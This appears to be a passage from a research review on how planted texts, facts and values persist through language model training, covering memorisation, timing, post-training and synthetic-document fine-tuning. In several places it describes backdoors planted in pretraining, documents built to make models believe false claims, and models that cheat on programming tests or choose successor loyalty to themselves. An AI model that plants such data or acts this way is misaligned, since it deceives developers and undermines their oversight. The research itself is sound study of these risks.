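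The weak point is that the model may have seen the texts again. Duan and colleagues counted a text as a repeat only if it shared at least 30 consecutive tokens with the passage. One of their examples is a blog disclaimer that tells readers to verify any "claim, statistic, quote or other representation" with the manufacturer. The model had to produce only about 26 tokens of that sentence, so another blog with the same sentence in a different disclaimer might not have counted. Another example is an automatic message from a chat forum that sends Spanish speakers to a different channel. The model could have learned either text from variants, like those that Huang, Yang and Potts found. Researchers could avoid this problem by inserting random strings once, withholding others, and checking whether noise or further training brings back only the planted ones.

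Duan's results also fit the forgetting curves better than they first appear to. Chang and Banaei measured the average log-probability of all their planted texts, while resurfacing involves a few passages that a model can nearly recite. The average can fall while a few passages persist. And when a model always picks the most probable token, a tiny shift in probability can change one word and then the rest of the output. A passage close to the threshold for exact recitation can therefore disappear from the output and return without much change in what the parameters store.

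Faster relearning would be another sign of a hidden trace. Banaei and colleagues planted some Wikipedia pages that had been in the model's earlier training data. Membership inference had an AUC of 0.957 when distinguishing these pages from similar ones that were not planted again. For pages absent from the earlier Wikipedia data, the AUC was 0.900. The difference fits the idea that old traces make a text easier to relearn, but the researchers did not randomize which pages were old or new, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

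There is strong evidence that planted texts become harder to detect with later training, but weaker evidence that they are erased. Duan's noise experiment makes complete erasure unlikely for at least some passages. For a typical text planted once, nobody has shown whether the missing part of the gain has been erased or is only hidden. Developers who need to remove someone's data therefore cannot treat a failure to detect it as proof that it is gone.

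### After post-training

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Banaei and colleagues put their planted model and its control through the same official programme, with identical data in an identical order. It began with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Next came preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics. These are the results for documents planted once:

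| Stage | Average effect per token | Share of the original effect | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.767 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.731 |
| After preference training | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.708 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.697 |

The effect fell to 70% and then rose to 90%, although neither model's preference training included the planted documents. Preference training may have stretched the model's log-probabilities in general, increasing both the difference between planted and withheld documents and the random variation. The rise could also be another case of a memory resurfacing, but stretching is a simpler explanation and fits the AUC better. Planted and withheld documents became slightly harder to tell apart, whereas a clearer trace should have made this easier.

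Post-training also changed which documents left the strongest traces. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32. For StackExchange posts, the AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while for research papers it rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737. An auditor could still use a finished assistant to test whether a large collection was in the training data, if they had suitable withheld texts and a similar model for comparison.

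Planted behaviours can survive as well. Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in pretraining data in a poisoning study separate from the one on counterfactual memorisation. Bordt and Pawelczyk reproduced two of these backdoors in their shared run, including the one that makes a model repeat its prompt. Banaei and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the effects of poisoned data persist through alignment, the part of post-training meant to make a model safe. In Souly's experiments, however, further training on the desired behaviour removed most of a backdoor's effect. The difference probably depends on how directly the later training addresses the planted behaviour.

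*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) planted values instead of facts. A language model wrote short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging each document by a written constitution and citing the constitution's articles by number. The researchers pretrained two 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens each, one with these comments throughout and one without them. They then trained both models on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant's answers expressed the planted values.

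To find out what came from pretraining, Minder and colleagues repeated the post-training for each of five articles, leaving out every conversation that cited it. The model with the comments still cited the missing article 21% as often, on average, as it did after the full post-training, while the model without the comments never cited it. Since the article appeared nowhere in the remaining conversations, the first model must have learned it in pretraining. The one article that the first model never cited was very rare in the pretraining comments. The 21% is not a retention figure like Chang's, because the comparison is with a model that learned about the article in both stages. It also depends on the other conversations, which taught the model to cite articles in its answers.

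Post-training strongly affected whether the model showed the planted values. When Minder and colleagues kept the same prompts but used ordinary answers, the comments no longer gave the model an advantage in moral dilemmas about risky AI behaviour. Someone who tested only this version might conclude that post-training had erased the values, although matching answers could bring them out.

The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. All the models became worse at following the constitution, but those that had trained on the comments from the start still followed it better than the others. Their refusal of harmful requests, learned in post-training, weakened more. On one set of direct requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples kept that share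 at about 2%.

This agrees with two earlier studies, cited in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), which found that behaviours learned in pretraining are harder to remove in post-training than the other way round. But the amount of planted text may explain part of the difference. Minder and colleagues placed comments in 51 million documents but used only 300,000 conversations in post-training. Values planted in only a few hundred documents might fade much sooner.

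## Whether it matters when in training a fact appears

Models forget, so the finished model is more likely to retain a text from near the end of training, because fewer steps follow that could weaken what it learned. Timing could also matter because a model might learn new facts more easily at one stage of training than at another, and because early data might change how it learns everything that comes later. These effects can work against each other, since a model could learn a fact quickly at the start of training and still forget it by the end.

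### What the finished model keeps

Wei and colleagues tested timing with six additional Hubble models, each with one billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. One trained on the planted items only in the first half of training, another only in the second half, and the other four each in a single quarter.

The model that trained on the items only in the first quarter showed no memorisation of them at the end of training. The model that trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than the ordinary perturbed model, which saw them at random points throughout the run. Checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps show that the first model learned Wikipedia passages and paraphrased sentences with a dose of 256 and then lost them. Its scores on these texts rose while copies kept appearing, peaked after the last one, and then fell.

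Copies in a single quarter are also closer together. At a dose of 256, a text appears about once every 190 steps over the whole run but once every 47 steps within a quarter. The last-quarter model could therefore have done better than the ordinary one because the copies were late, because they were close together, or both. Comparing the first quarter with the last avoids this problem because both have the same spacing.

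Wei and colleagues recommend that developers place sensitive text early in training. This can help only if no more copies appear later. Even then, the text may leave a trace in the model after tests stop detecting it.

### Elapsed steps and the learning rate

Texts that appear late in training are followed by fewer steps, but the learning rate is usually lower by then. A lower rate reduces both what the model learns from each copy and the damage that later steps can do to what it has learned. In the Hubble runs, the learning rate rose to 0.0004 during the first 5% of training and then fell along a cosine curve to 0.00004. The table gives approximate values calculated from that schedule. The last column is the sum of the learning rates over all steps after each quarter, as a share of the total for the run, which is a rough measure of how much the parameters can still change.

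| Quarter in which the items appear | Average learning rate | Steps still to come | Summed learning rate still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00035 | 75% | 60% |
| Second | 0.00030 | 50% | 25% |
| Third | 0.00016 | 25% | 7% |
| Last | 0.00006 | 0% | 0% |

Items planted in the last quarter of training left a stronger trace than those planted in the first, even though the learning rate was on average only about a sixth as high. Under this schedule, having no further training afterwards outweighed the smaller updates. But the runs cannot show how much of the forgetting of early items was due to the number of later steps and how much to the size of those steps.

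A researcher could randomly assign each item to one quarter of a single training run, show each item the same number of times, and keep the learning rate constant. Scoring every item 5,000 steps after its last copy would show whether the model learns and keeps new text better at some stages than at others. Scoring all the items at the end of the run would also include the effect of how many steps had passed since each item's last copy. A second run with the same assignments but a falling learning rate would show how the learning rate schedule affects the results.

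The effect of timing can depend heavily on the learning-rate schedule. In fine-tuning, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that canaries appearing late in training left the strongest trace when the learning rate was constant. But in one model with a falling rate, the trace was weaker the later the last copy of a canary appeared.

### Whether later checkpoints learn new facts more easily

Chang and colleagues inserted their invented passages at several checkpoints of OLMo and found that later checkpoints were no better at learning them than earlier ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, used a slightly modified version of the same passages and found that later checkpoints did worse.

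One study took checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and trained each on 205,000 biomedical texts, inserting the passages with the planted facts ten times during training. It measured learning by the relative improvement in the log-probability of the missing words in fill-in-the-blank probes, and forgetting by the loss of accuracy on six general benchmarks. The final checkpoints learned less and forgot more than earlier ones. Checkpoints from about the middle of pretraining tended to reach the best final scores, because the early ones were still weak at language.

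Kim and colleagues attribute the decline to a narrowing in how the model uses its feed-forward layers, the parts of the network in which researchers believe it stores much of its factual knowledge. Each such layer holds a large set of vectors and outputs a weighted sum of them. If pᵢ is vector i's average share of the total weight, then the knowledge entropy of the layer is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and the model's knowledge entropy is the sum over all layers. With four vectors that contribute equally, H is 1.39. If one contributes 97% and the others 1% each, H is 0.17. Knowledge entropy fell throughout pretraining, and Kim and colleagues suggest that new facts then keep overwriting the same few vectors.

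Across checkpoints, knowledge entropy and learning had a correlation of 0.94. This alone is weak evidence that entropy affects learning, because anything else that changes steadily during pretraining would also correlate with learning. So the researchers altered the final checkpoint, scaling up the parameters that control the less active half of the vectors. The altered model generally learned more and forgot less, and scaling those parameters down had the opposite effect. But the scaled-up model still did worse than a mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy, and the same change tended to harm earlier checkpoints, so low entropy is at most part of the explanation.

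The conflict with Chang's result may come from how the two groups continued training. Chang and colleagues resumed ordinary pretraining. Kim and colleagues switched to biomedical texts and, in their main experiments, trained every checkpoint at a learning rate of 0.0004. Because the rate falls during pretraining, this was a much bigger jump for the last checkpoints than for the early ones, and may have disrupted what they had stored. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with general web text, larger batches and learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, so the subject matter probably isn't the whole explanation. The jump in learning rate could still be a cause, because even 0.0001 may have been higher than the rate the final checkpoint had reached.

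The two studies also measured different things. Chang and colleagues looked for the peak within 50 steps of an insertion, while Kim and colleagues tested the models after the whole round of training, by which time the models had forgotten some of what they learned. A late checkpoint could learn as much from each passage as an early one but forget more of it before the test. Measuring both the peak and the final score, with each checkpoint trained at the learning rate it had already reached, would help settle the question. Neither study supports the idea that more pretraining helps a model learn isolated facts faster.

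Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, notes that Lesci and colleagues analyzed the Pythia models and found that training on a batch had the largest immediate effect early in training, at every model size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Later batches had a smaller immediate effect, but it lasted longer. The falling learning rate probably contributed to both differences.

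### The plateau before a model learns facts

At the start of training, a model may be unable to store facts about individuals. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the models on new wordings of the biographies.

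The models first learned how common each answer was. Their loss then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that uses these frequencies but has no information about any particular person. With 200 equally common birthplaces, for example, that loss would be log 200, or about 5.3. The models began to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The researchers suggest that a model may need several biographies of the same person to learn that the attributes belong to that person.

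During the plateau, the models' attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions in a text, was changing so that they could use information from the person's name when predicting an attribute. Until this works, an error in predicting the birthplace hardly changes the parameters that process the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by giving an untrained model the attention patterns of a trained one, and the plateau disappeared.

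They conclude that the final model does not retain data from before the end of the plateau, so early training is a good time for synthetic practice data. They also tried training on facts about a small group of people first and then about everyone. This shortened the plateau, and the final models knew more facts than models trained on everyone from the start. Presenting facts about some people more often throughout training also shortened the plateau, but slowed learning about the rest.

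In another experiment, Zucchet and colleagues regularly changed the set of people in the data and found that new people became easier to learn as training went on. This seems to contradict the results with OLMo, but Zucchet and colleagues' models began with no way of recalling facts about a person, whereas the OLMo checkpoints had probably passed this stage long before. A model may improve rapidly at learning facts while it builds this ability, and not much afterwards.

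Scores on Hubble's early items rose before they fell, so the plateau does not explain why those items disappeared. The plateau also doesn't show that developers should save all new facts for a separate final stage. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on new people, accuracy on facts about the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people only partly prevented this.

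### Early data that changes later learning

In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) began training small language models on data that contained no facts. Each sequence gave instructions that add symbols to a stack or remove the most recent one, followed by the symbols that remain. For example, "add A, add B, remove, add C" leaves A and C. These sequences made up about 1% of the pretraining tokens.

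The researchers inserted stack training before, during or after the language pretraining of a model with 135 million parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on questions that require several pieces of information, such as the birthplace of a film's director. Stack training at the start gave the largest improvement. Inserting it 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through gave smaller gains, and inserting it after all the language data gave none on average. The gain from early stack training lasted through billions of tokens of ordinary text.

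A falling learning rate does not explain why the later stack training helped less. Shinnick and colleagues gave the stack training a separate optimiser, paused the language schedule while it ran, and tried several learning rates for the training at the end. The largest gain was only 3.9 points on a 0-to-100 answer-overlap score, and the improvement was concentrated in questions where each step depends on the one before. When the instructions removed the oldest symbol instead of the newest, the models did worse than those with no such early training.

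Early data can also protect a skill against later training. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models on web text with different amounts of music-related text mixed in. They then trained each model on the music texts until it stopped improving, and fine-tuned it on chemistry. Before the chemistry training, all the models predicted new music texts about equally well. Afterwards, those with more music text in their pretraining data had forgotten less.

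These models had also trained on more music in total, so Feng and colleagues then had every model make one pass through the same music texts, divided differently between pretraining and the later stage. Moving texts into pretraining made the models worse at music before the chemistry training but better after it. The researchers conclude that it is best to put some of the texts in each stage. These controlled comparisons used models with 135 million parameters, but mixing also helped in broader tests on models with one billion parameters.

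Feng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on a simplified two-layer linear network. The network learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and later training cannot strengthen a pattern whose strength in it is exactly zero. If a pattern has strength β in the music texts and these make up a share α of pretraining, its effective strength in pretraining is αβ. Once αβ passes a threshold, the network represents the pattern separately, and chemistry training doesn't change it because the pattern doesn't occur in chemistry texts. Without any music in pretraining, the network can learn music only by changing patterns that also occur in chemistry texts, and chemistry training then overwrites those changes. The proof shows how early mixing could help, but real language models are not linear and may work differently.

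*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) reports a harmful effect of early data, called primacy bias. Harwani and Zheng trained models with 100 million to one billion parameters. For the first half of training, the models saw either English or other data (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, they all trained on 75% English and 25% other data. At every size, the models that started with other data had a higher final loss on English.

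However, the models that started with English trained on 2.3 times as much of it in total. Harwani and Zheng consider each half long enough for learning to level off, but the largest models processed only about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter over the whole run, so they could easily have benefited from more English at any point. The researchers' remedy was to replace 30% of the updates with English examples throughout training, which lowered the English loss but also increased the amount of English. To test order alone, they would need to give both groups the same texts in a different sequence.

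Their experiments with small image classifiers are better evidence for a lasting effect. These networks trained first on either correct or random labels, then for four times as long on mostly correct ones, until accuracy stopped improving. Small networks that started with random labels remained less accurate than those that started with correct ones, but the gap was much smaller in larger networks. Random labels contain nothing useful, so this is a harsher test than starting with German or code.

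### Facts late and skills early

These results suggest placing isolated facts late in training and general skills early. A plausible reason is that later text rarely mentions an invented person, so nothing refreshes the fact after its last copy. A skill such as keeping track of nested operations may also be useful for ordinary text, so later training could maintain it and build on it. Zucchet's warm-up fits this pattern, because learning about the first group of people teaches the model how to recall facts, which helps it learn about everyone else.

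The evidence for a general rule is still limited. None of these studies planted facts and skills in the same run, and they differ in model size, amount of data and test. Shinnick's results are also too narrow to describe as "general skills", because a small change to the instructions removed the benefit. Feng's music texts contain both facts and patterns of style, and the researchers mixed them into pretraining instead of placing them at the beginning.

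Skills can also benefit from late training. In Feng's experiment with a fixed amount of music, the models that saw all of it in post-training were the best at music right after that stage. Mixing some in earlier helped only once the models had gone through the chemistry training. A developer who expects no further training might therefore prefer to put both facts and skills late, while one who expects users to fine-tune the model has more reason to introduce some of the material early.

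Researchers could test this directly by planting invented facts and an invented skill, such as a new arithmetic operation. They could randomly assign the facts to different periods within one run, but the skill would need several runs because practice in one period could affect learning in all later ones. They would then test each model at the end of pretraining and again after fine-tuning on something unrelated.

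### Traces of the training order

A model can also retain information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of questions and answers, one after another. The questions were about famous people, but the researchers replaced each name with a random string so that the model could not connect it with anything from pretraining. They then asked new questions about these people and recorded the model's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes text.

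The average activations for the six sets lay approximately along a straight line, in the order of training. A simple classifier could use the activations to tell people in the first set from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for people it had not trained on. When the researchers mixed all six sets from the start of training, the classifier's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. With additional fine-tuning, the model could name the correct stage for new people about 80% of the time.

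The position on the line mostly reflects how recently the model trained on a set. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an earlier set again, that set moved to the most recent end. But training on a set for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved it in that direction, so a set can appear more recent because the model trained on it more. After 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, the classifier still distinguished the first set from the last with about 63% accuracy, even though the model had trained on all of them equally recently.

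The order of texts in ordinary pretraining leaves a trace in the model's probabilities. Potts describes a test of whether a suspect model is a copy or modified version of an original, which he published with Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues in 2025. The tester takes texts from the original model's training data and checks whether their order in training correlates with the log-probabilities that the suspect model gives them. Subtracting an unrelated model's log-probabilities corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others.

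If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model's loss on a text should not correlate with when that text appeared in training. The shuffle works like the coin toss in a planted-fact experiment, but it determines when each text appears instead of whether it appears. In one run that Potts describes, Kuditipudi, Huang and Zhu measured the loss of a checkpoint from step 80,000 on batches from steps 5,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000. The loss was higher on older batches. A model trained on a different sequence of texts showed no such pattern. This test for copied models still works after someone fine-tunes the copy or continues training it on the original data in a new order.

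The Pythia paper had earlier found that models were no more likely to memorise passages seen near the end of training than those seen near the beginning. Potts suggests that the paper missed the effect of timing because it counted only word-for-word reproduction as memorisation.

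## Planting during fine-tuning, and effects on behaviour beyond recall

Most planting experiments use fine-tuning, mainly because it takes far less compute than pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used about 20,000 GPU-hours for each pretraining run, too many for them to repeat any run with a different random seed. Schwarzschild and colleagues needed only 313 training steps for some of their canary runs, so they could repeat each comparison three times. Fine-tuning also lets researchers work with models they could not pretrain themselves. Every run can start from the same finished model, so only the planted text differs.

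Planted items are much more concentrated in fine-tuning than in pretraining. A text with a dose of 16 came up about once every 3,000 steps in the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens. In a 313-step fine-tuning run, a canary with the same dose comes up about once every 20 steps. With 64 such canaries, planted examples make up a tenth of the training data, compared with 0.08% of the tokens in Hubble. There is little other text to make the model forget them. The model has also already learned language and many facts before fine-tuning, and a planted text may build on or contradict these facts.

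### Dose, placement and other canaries

Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They added a made-up customer name and a random four-digit code to 64 of the examples, hiding the code in the question and writing it out in the answer. These canaries replaced ordinary examples, so the amount of training stayed the same. The table gives the median exposure score, which is about 1 for codes the model has not learned and can reach 13.3.

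| Placement of the copies | 8 copies | 16 copies |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 5.2 | 9.3 |
| Middle fifth | 8.9 | – |
| Spread evenly | 8.9 | 13.3 |
| Last fifth | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Eight copies placed late in training left a stronger trace than sixteen placed early. The dose required also depended on the model and the task. Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on questions about financial reports, had a median exposure of only 2.5 at a dose of 16 but reached the maximum at 32.

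The learning rate was constant in all these runs. In another set of runs with GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers compared a constant rate with one that fell along a cosine curve. At a dose of 8, median exposure for early, middle and late copies was 3.7, 8.7 and 13.3 with the constant rate, but 8.8, 8.2 and 1.3 with the falling one. If the rate fell to zero, it averaged about 3% of its starting value in the last fifth of training, so the late copies would hardly have changed the model. In Hubble, where late items left the stronger trace, the rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, and the early items had tens of thousands of steps to fade. The GPT-OSS-20B comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule's shape, because the falling rate started at twice the constant one.

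Canaries seemed to be memorised less well when their copies were close together. In a model that also processes images, the researchers planted each canary twice, with the copies 16, 63 or 125 steps apart, and kept the last copy at the same step. The widest gap gave higher exposure than the narrowest. But it also put the first copy earlier in training, before the learning rate had fallen as far, so the spacing itself may not be the cause.

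How well a model memorises a canary can depend as much on the other canaries in the run as on that canary's own dose. When all 32 canaries in the financial task had a dose of 4, their median exposure was 1.1, which is hardly distinguishable from no memorisation. When canaries with a dose of 4 shared a run with others that appeared 16, 64 or 256 times, their median exposure was 13.3. The number of canary examples also rose from 128 to 2,720, or from 0.5% to 10% of the data, so the effect could come from the higher doses of the other canaries or from the greater amount of canary text.

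In a further experiment that kept that amount constant, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on emails with 64 canaries whose last copies came about 95% of the way through training. They added 64 other canaries whose last copies came either shortly before or shortly after those of the original ones. Moving the added canaries from after the originals to before them raised exposure for 86% of the originals, with a median increase of 4.8. The added canaries may have taught the model to link a name to a code, but exposure did not rise in the one run where the researchers replaced them with 512 different canaries that appeared once each.

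This interference can reverse a conclusion. A researcher who mixed doses in one fine-tuning run might conclude that four copies are enough for memorisation, although four copies without the heavily repeated canaries leave almost no trace. The Hubble models also mix doses, and Wei and colleagues' check for interference could not have revealed this problem because it separated different kinds of text but not different doses. The interference is probably smaller in the Hubble models, because planted text is such a small part of their data.

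### Facts that contradict what the model knows

In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested whether the content of a planted fact affects how long a model remembers it. They wrote five paragraphs that contradict common knowledge, each with four to six unusual keywords, and 200 rewordings of each paragraph. For comparison, they made a mundane version, in which the same keywords fit their context, and a scrambled version with the words in random order. They inserted these texts one at a time while fine-tuning Google's 8-billion-parameter PaLM model on ordinary instructions. Then they measured how often the model's most probable next token was the right keyword.

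The model still predicted keywords from the contradictory paragraphs 10,000 steps after the last insertion, and it retained some keywords even when a paragraph had been inserted only 10 times. It forgot the mundane and scrambled versions much sooner.

Training changes a model more when the correct token is improbable, which could explain why contradictory facts outlasted mundane ones. This does not explain why scrambled text faded, since its keywords were improbable too. Perhaps the model can connect a coherent false claim with things it already represents. With only five facts, the result could depend on the particular paragraphs. Most of these runs also used batches of two examples, so a planted paragraph made up half of every batch it was in.

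In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, the same group (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) then studied how planted facts affect unrelated answers. They had a Google model write 1,320 short texts, a collection called Outlandish. Each text ends in one of 12 keywords, each a colour, place, job or food. The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain truths to scrambled words. One text states that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model gave vermilion as a possible colour of polluted water.

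The researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on each text, putting it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples. They measured leakage, which they call priming, with test prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is":

priming = average over the test prompts of (probability of the keyword after training ÷ its probability before)

If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, but the model would still output another colour 99% of the time. A high score does not always mean the model gives wrong answers. Comparisons between texts with the same keyword are fair because the test prompts and starting probabilities are identical.

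The best predictor of leakage was the probability the model gave the keyword in its text before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand tended to leak into other answers, while those above it leaked very little. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. When Sun and colleagues planted two texts on different themes together, each leaked as much as it did alone, so planted items do not always interfere with one another in fine-tuning.

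The researchers also found two remedies, which reduced leakage by 50% to 95% while the models still learned the planted text. Stepping-stone augmentation rewrites the text so that intermediate descriptions lead up to the surprising keyword. The other, ignore-k, discards the largest parameter changes from training on the text and keeps the smaller ones, whereas pruning usually keeps the largest.

### When rote pairs become usable knowledge

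Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could memorise biographies in one wording and still fail most questions about them. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, show that memorised pairs can become usable with very little further training. They invented 100 pairs for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on the two names with a meaningless token between them. After 20 passes through the data, the model answered 36% of ordinary prompts about the pairs correctly. Then they trained it for one pass on ordinary prompts about 10, 50 or all 100 of the pairs for each relation:

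| Pairs used in the second stage | One wording | Two wordings | Ten wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 88% | 89% |
| 50 | 76% | 93% | 91% |
| 100 | 79% | 94% | 95% |

More thorough memorisation before the second stage improved accuracy on new wordings. In a test with invented book-author pairs, the model could reproduce 48% of the pairs after 3 passes, and the second stage brought its accuracy on new wordings to only 35%. After 10 passes it could reproduce all the pairs, and the same second stage brought its accuracy on new wordings to 98%.

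The difference from Allen-Zhu and Li's result may come from what the models had learned beforehand. Qwen had learned in pretraining what a mother is and how people ask about one, so it only had to connect the meaningless token with a familiar relation. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch. The biographies they used also put several facts between a person's name and later details, whereas here the two names were almost adjacent.

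Rote learning does not always produce a general rule. In some of the OpenAI email runs, the input contained the canary's code in binary. After training on 64 copies of each canary, two Qwen models could convert all 64 training codes to decimal digits but none of 256 new ones.

### Planting a description to change behaviour

A model might answer questions about a planted statement correctly without acting on it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether models act on descriptions of fictional chatbots. They fine-tuned models on text saying, for example, that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but included no examples of its replies. Then they prompted the models to answer as Pangolin. Models could follow the description only if the training data included many paraphrases of it, and larger models did better.

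Researchers have since scaled this up into synthetic-document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of realistic documents that treat a claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, started each set with a description of a world where the claim holds. A model proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then wrote and revised the documents. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. When they left out the web pages and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model brought up the planted claim in unrelated answers, much as Outlandish keywords leak.

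One planted claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test whether the model used it, Slocum and colleagues asked for tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. They also told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Most planted claims survived these tests, while claims given only in the prompt often did not. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that training a model to accept facts from its prompt helped, but those facts still withstood challenges less well than facts planted through 10,000 documents each.

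Plausibility limited how fully models adopted planted facts. A model trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. These detected most planted falsehoods but not the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's original training data ended. The model often favoured the false version of such news even before training on the documents, so a high score afterwards does not by itself measure the documents' effect.

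### Text about users and AI systems

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used a stronger control. They wrote four versions of the same 12,358 documents about people using AI chatbots, giving the users a different motive in each. Users mostly want to help others in the first version, mostly want to exploit others in the second, pursue legitimate personal goals in the third, and just want to finish a task in the fourth. Because the tasks, settings and types of document match, differences between the trained models probably come from the motives.

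The researchers then had copies of Qwen3-32B play a game. The model has $10 and can send some of it to another player, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return. In one test the model received a record of ten past exchanges in which the player had returned little. In another, a random device with the same record decided the return.

| Documents describe users as | Sent to a person | Sent to a device |
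|---|---|---|
| Helping others | $4.30 | $5.40 |
| Exploiting others | $0.08 | $7.19 |

The model trained on exploitative users therefore showed distrust of people in particular, not just less willingness to risk money. But the results were not consistent across versions of the game. After only three bad exchanges, both models sent nothing. In a second model family, OLMo, the model trained on helpful users sent more to the device as well.

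In a simulation of a shared resource, the researchers put one of the trained models in a group with four others that used the resource sustainably. All 15 groups with the model trained on documents describing users as exploitative exhausted the resource within a year, while 14 of 15 groups with the model trained on documents describing users as helpful lasted the year. The documents described users' motives and did not teach this game, so the training changed more than the model's answers about users. The models' beliefs about users still shifted when the researchers rewrote the documents to avoid describing how assistants behave.

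Tice and colleagues planted synthetic documents during pretraining in which AI systems act either well or badly in risky situations. These documents made up about 1% of the data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers then tested them on 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what developers and users intend. For instance, an AI might have to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The researchers had written documents for 2,671 of the questions and none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

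| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on the documents about aligned AI reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points on the questions they covered and by 34 on the others. A test of planted facts would subtract the second figure from the first, leaving an effect of only 2 points, because it treats improvement on withheld items as something to remove. The researchers hoped for that improvement, and they could detect it only by comparison with a model trained without the documents.

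The gap between models remained after post-training. But each version was pretrained only once, and choosing between two written options is a weak test of what a model would do when it can act. The same language model wrote all the questions, so the trained models may partly have learned which kind of option sounds like the good one.

### Stating a principle without following it

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, planted a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter even when it costs more. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest option led to the same choice. When the charter and the cheapest option later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The rate fell to 13% in a second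 model, fine-tuned with 164 of the examples (2%) favouring profit over the charter. In conversation, both models could recall the charter's rules, and they endorsed them about equally often.

Even when all the examples followed the charter, the model applied the rules missing from those examples just 53% of the time. A model never trained on the charter applied them 19% of the time. Removing demonstrations of those rules from the documents, leaving only descriptions, weakened the effect further. Some of what looks like learning from a description may therefore be imitation of behaviour shown in the documents.

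In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar difference between what a model says and how it behaves. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests can become misaligned in other ways. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents written to present such cheating as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. After reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. Telling the model in its prompt during training that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misalignment.

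In another experiment, Jose and Stastny planted a new link between cheating and particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat adopted those views. The researchers conclude that documents can create new associations more reliably than override old ones. The difficulty of overriding old associations resembles Slocum's result with implausible facts, but it is harder to notice because the model passes the usual tests of belief.

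### Datasets with surprising side effects

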